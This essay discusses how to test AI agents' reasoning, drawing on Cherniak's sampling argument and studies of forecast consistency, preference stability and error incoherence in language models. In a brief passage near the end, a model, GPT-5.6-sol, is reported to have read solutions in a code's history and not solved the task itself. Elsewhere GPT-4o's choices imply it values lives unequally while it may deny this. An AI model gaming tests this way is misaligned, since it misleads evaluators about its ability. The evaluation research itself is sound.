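A wrong answer from an AI agent may mean that it reasons badly, or only that it stopped too soon or never received a fact it needed. A tester has to tell these causes apart but can try only a tiny fraction of the situations the agent will meet. Cherniak argued in 1988 that nobody can do better than test a sample when a program is as complicated as a mind.

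### Why testers have to sample

Many cognitive scientists then hoped to write a program that would model a whole human mind. Cherniak estimated that it would contain about three million items, including words, facts, memories, faces and movements. This would make it at least 100 times as large as the software that the United States was planning for missile defence, which might have run to ten million lines. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel in 1985 and argued that nobody would be able to trust even the missile-defence software.

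Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program always gives the right output. But in the 1980s they had done this only for very short programs, and every proof Parnas had seen was for a program of well under 500 lines. Cherniak added that the proof for a huge program would be so long that it would probably contain mistakes too. That objection is weaker now, because computers can check proofs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. But a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires, and nobody can write an exact specification for a mind, as engineers did for seL4.

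A mind's program would also be hard to test piece by piece. The parts of a computer disk work independently, so a manufacturer can test some of them and trust the rest. But each step of a program depends on the steps before it, and 40 yes-or-no choices in a row allow about a trillion paths. Beliefs also affect one another, so one error can lead to many. Cherniak pointed out that people limit this damage by not drawing every consequence of their beliefs, since a mistake in one compartment of memory often stays there.

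Finally, because the program would have to rely on heuristics, a tester can only ask whether it is right often enough in the cases that matter, not whether it is always correct.

If an agent failed 1 per cent of the time, its chance of passing 300 tests in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A tester who sees it pass all 300 can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million cases, she would need to see it pass about three million tests in a row. Both figures assume that she draws her cases at random from the ones the agent will actually face, and Cherniak thought this was the hardest part of testing. He quoted the computer scientist Richard Karp, who asked how anyone could know "what the population of problem instances is going to be".

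Which cases matter also depends on what people want. A delivery agent might handle a million parcels of books and one heart for a transplant. A random sample would almost certainly leave out the heart, so somebody has to decide to include it.

Cherniak did not conclude that people should refuse to use imperfect programs. Engineers design bridges with calculators that make rounding errors, because they expect serious errors to be rare and easy to recognise. That confidence is harder to have in an AI agent, because its mistakes may look just like its good work.

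### How well the argument fits neural networks

Cherniak predicted that neural networks would be even harder to evaluate than ordinary programs. He was right that they are harder to prove correct. A language model has billions of weights and no complete specification of what it should do. When it makes a mistake, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct.

Other parts of Cherniak's argument apply less well to language models. The code that runs a language model is fairly short and regular, because it repeats the same few operations in every layer. Programmers could check this code thoroughly but would learn very little about the model's behaviour, which depends on the weights. Developers also don't need a model to reproduce the human mind and its mistakes. Cherniak allowed that a program with a different and simpler structure might match the full range of intelligent human behaviour.

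Sampling is also much easier with a language model than with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that researchers can reset a model's memory, examine its internal activity, and change that activity to observe the effects. They can also ask the same question a thousand times without the model retaining the earlier exchanges. A neural network is therefore easier to test than a person, although it is harder to prove correct than ordinary software.

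### What a contradiction shows

Consistency tests are attractive because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. If an agent says that a train will probably be late and also that it will probably be on time, at least one answer is wrong. But an agent can contradict itself for very different reasons.

A conflict between an agent's commitments may be too hard for the agent to find. For example, a delivery agent that promises a thousand customers delivery times that no set of routes could meet may have no feasible way to discover this. In that case, its mistake shows only that it is finite.

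An agent may also fail to bring the relevant facts together. The assistant that suggested almond flour to a user with a nut allergy had the allergy in its notes, but its software never included that note in the model's input. This is a fault in the agent's memory, and a designer may be able to fix it without improving the model's reasoning.

A failure is serious when an agent misses an easy inference despite having all the premises in view and enough time to make it. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent reads "Khan is on leave all week" and "Khan is on duty on Friday", one after the other, and then says that both can be right when someone asks. Limits on memory or computing power would not excuse that answer. One such failure would not show that the agent has no beliefs, because Cherniak's minimal conditions require an agent to make only some of the useful inferences. Repeated failures of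 this kind would count heavily against it.

### Do a model's forecasts agree with one another?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked eight language models for the probabilities of real events. They took some questions from prediction markets and generated others from news articles, then used a language model to write logically related questions, such as their negations. For most models, they ran ten kinds of consistency check, each on 500 sets of questions.

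They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. If the model gives probability a to a statement and b to its negation, the profit in their imaginary market is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)) dollars.

When a and b add up to 1, the two square roots also add up to 1 and the profit is zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about one cent, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Mia's credences of 0.7 and 0.5 about her train would give about four cents. An error of the same size gives a larger profit when the probabilities are extreme. The total of 0.89 and 0.01 differs from 1 by 0.1, as does the total of 0.5 and 0.6, but the first pair gives the trader more than five times the profit.

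The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed five of the checks.

| What consistency requires | Failures on market questions | Failures on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same question get the same probability. | 56% | 53% |
| The probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1. | 58% | 52% |
| If P implies Q, Q is at least as probable as P. | 27% | 18% |
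| The probability of "P and Q" falls within the limits set by those of P and Q. | 24% | 23% |
| The probability of P, times that of Q if P is true, equals that of "P and Q". | 41% | 66% |

In the second row, o1-mini failed about as often when the two questions meant the same thing as when one negated the other. Much of the trouble therefore probably came from its giving different estimates each time, not from misunderstanding negation. The figures in the third and fourth rows are lower partly because these checks allow a range of answers.

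Paleka and colleagues also asked each question in a separate query, so o1-mini had no access to its earlier answers. Mia could compare her two numbers and correct them. The experiment shows that o1-mini had no stable probability for many of these events, but it does not show that the model would accept an obvious contradiction if given both answers together. To find out, a tester could include the first answer in the second query. She should also use newer models, since the ones tested all date from 2024.

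Some of the checks were a useful guide to forecast accuracy. On the market questions, models that did better on the check in the last row also made more accurate forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92. But on the news questions, models that were more consistent about negation made slightly less accurate forecasts. The sample of models was small, and better models may be better at both the checks and forecasting.

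Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more consistent by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to agree. It improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on the others or become more accurate. This fits Thorstad's warning against pursuing coherence for its own sake. A forecaster could pass the checks on rewording and negation perfectly by giving every event a probability of 50 per cent.

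### Do models have stable preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much more order in models' preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the options in both orders and combined the answers.

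In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle of preferences. A model that chose at random would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles. The larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility.

This is good evidence that the models' choices follow a pattern, but the method makes them look more consistent than they are. If a model always picks whichever outcome is listed as option A, it counts as indifferent between the two outcomes after the researchers combine both orders, although its answers depended entirely on position. Random sets of three are also an easy test, because most will contain outcomes that differ greatly in value. A harder test would look for sets like the one that gave the car buyer circular preferences, which consisted of three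 similar cars, each better in some respects and worse in others.

Mazeika and colleagues found some instability themselves. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny any such preference when asked directly. That conflict is hard to detect in a single conversation because it appears only across many separate choices.

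*The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), reports stronger evidence of instability. They repeatedly asked Anthropic's Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and it gave a different response nearly every time. The two findings are compatible, because an average can be stable when the individual answers are not. A model that chooses x over y seven times in ten has a stable tendency, but someone who relies on it for a single important decision has a three in ten chance of getting y.

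### Are a model's mistakes systematic?

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose a train is 10 minutes late. A model that always estimates 12 minutes has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that estimates 8 minutes half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

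They tested Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts had more erratic errors than shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

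As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. This is roughly what one would predict from a minimal-rationality view, on which improvement should remove the easy failures first. But the support is weak, because the experiment varied the difficulty of the questions rather than that of noticing a contradiction.

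In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong writer RobertM objects that this measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A nearly perfect model could score close to 1 if its few remaining errors were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM adds that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. In reply, one of the researchers agreed with some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

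The result about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that on many questions, a long argument can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. The erratic errors would then come from the questions rather than from a weakness in the models. The experiment can't rule this out. Under either explanation, it makes sense to be more careful when relying on a model that has reasoned for an unusually long time.

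Knowing whether errors are systematic is useful because random ones are easier to remove. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is easy for forecasts, but an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### Does a language model have beliefs at all?

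Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no real knowledge, because it only predicts which words come next. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, yet people keep track of the truth about many things because it helps them survive. A language model might likewise keep track of which sentences are true because doing so helps it predict text.

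Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for treating an internal state of a model as something like a belief:

- It must be accurate on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- It must be reasonably coherent. For example, a state that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- It must work in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
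- The model must use it in producing its output.

A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, so on this account there is no sharp line between having beliefs and lacking them.

Researchers look for these states with probes, which are small programs meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. This failure of the probes doesn't show that the model's beliefs were incoherent.

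Cherniak's conditions concern what an agent infers and does, and don't mention its internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein thought that language models in 2024 did too little for anyone to read their beliefs from their behaviour. There is now much more behaviour to study. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. It is hard to see how an agent could do this without drawing many useful conclusions from what it reads and acting on them. If it also avoids too many actions that make no sense given its information and task, it meets the minimal conditions.

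Cherniak offered these conditions as necessary for having beliefs, not as sufficient. Emily Bender and others doubt that a system trained only on text can connect its words to the world, and good reasoning by the system would not remove that doubt. The agents' success does show, however, that their mistakes are no longer a good argument against their having beliefs.

It is less clear whether the beliefs belong to the model or to each run. If every run of a model treats Paris as the capital of France, we can reasonably attribute that belief to the model. But when separate runs gave an election different probabilities, it would be more accurate to say that each run had its own estimate. Separate runs share general knowledge but have no access to one another's conclusions. This makes them a little like the sealed compartments that amounted to two persons in Cherniak's extreme case.

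### What uneven ability shows

On Cherniak's cluster view, no particular inference is essential to rationality, so the inferences an agent finds easy or hard could be quite different from those a person does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models. If both kinds of task take people about equally long, the agents' order of difficulty differs from the human one.

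But these figures measure success on whole tasks, whereas the cluster view is about inferences. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake will complete about 78 per cent of 12-step tasks and 24 per cent of 70-step tasks. A gap like the one OpenAI found could therefore arise even if every step were equally easy for the agent. Differences in tools, or in how easily the agent can check its work, could also contribute.

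A better test would give people and AI agents the same list of single inferences, with all the premises in view, and compare which ones each group finds hard. Evnine would expect every competent reasoner to manage a few basic inferences, such as inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". An agent that could prove difficult theorems but regularly failed to make that inference would be strong evidence for Cherniak. The failures on negation in Paleka's experiment are not such evidence, because the model never had both answers in view.

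Even without settling that dispute, testers should not assume that an AI agent that passes hard tests will pass easy ones. Examiners often assume this about people and are usually right, but tests of an AI agent need to include the easy cases as well.

### Designing a resource-aware test

A tester can distinguish the causes of an agent's failure by giving it the same kind of problem under different conditions. The hospital's scheduling agent could be tested this way.

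| What the agent receives | What it has to do | What repeated failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Khan's leave and Khan's shift in separate stored notes | Prepare Friday's rota | Its memory does not bring related facts together. |
| Both notes in its context, among 200 others | Prepare Friday's rota | It overlooks facts it could use. |
| Only the two notes | Say whether both can be right | It cannot make an easy inference. |
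| Rules for 60 nurses that no rota can satisfy, though no two rules conflict | Say whether a rota is possible | The problem may be too hard for it. |

The test should include some notes that don't conflict, because otherwise an agent could pass by always reporting a conflict. It should also repeat each case to distinguish occasional slips from regular mistakes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that erratic errors have several causes that need different remedies, so the tester should keep the agent's full output as well as its score.

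For each attempt, she should record how much time and reasoning she allowed, how much text was in the context, and which notes and tools the agent could use. Tools matter because an agent may use them to find the answer instead of working it out, as GPT-5.6-sol did when it read solutions in the code's history. She should also record which premises reached the model. The software may not retrieve a stored note, and if nobody checks, a failure of memory will look like a failure of reasoning.

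Difficulty is harder to record, because how hard people find a problem is an unreliable guide to how hard it is for the agent. The tester could measure difficulty by giving the agent similar problems with all the premises in view and several time limits. She has to do this before the main test, on different problems. If she judged difficulty by the agent's failures in the main test, she could excuse every mistake by saying the problem was too hard.

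The test should also impose the same limits the agent will have at work. Suppose the scheduling agent finds every conflict when it can reason for ten minutes, but the hospital gives it ten seconds. The ten-minute result shows that the agent can make the inferences, but the hospital still needs to know how many conflicts it will miss in ten seconds. For the impossible rota, the best answer in that time may be "I could not find a rota that works". A tester who accepts only "possible" or "impossible" would mark this as a failure and encourage developers to prefer an agent that guesses.
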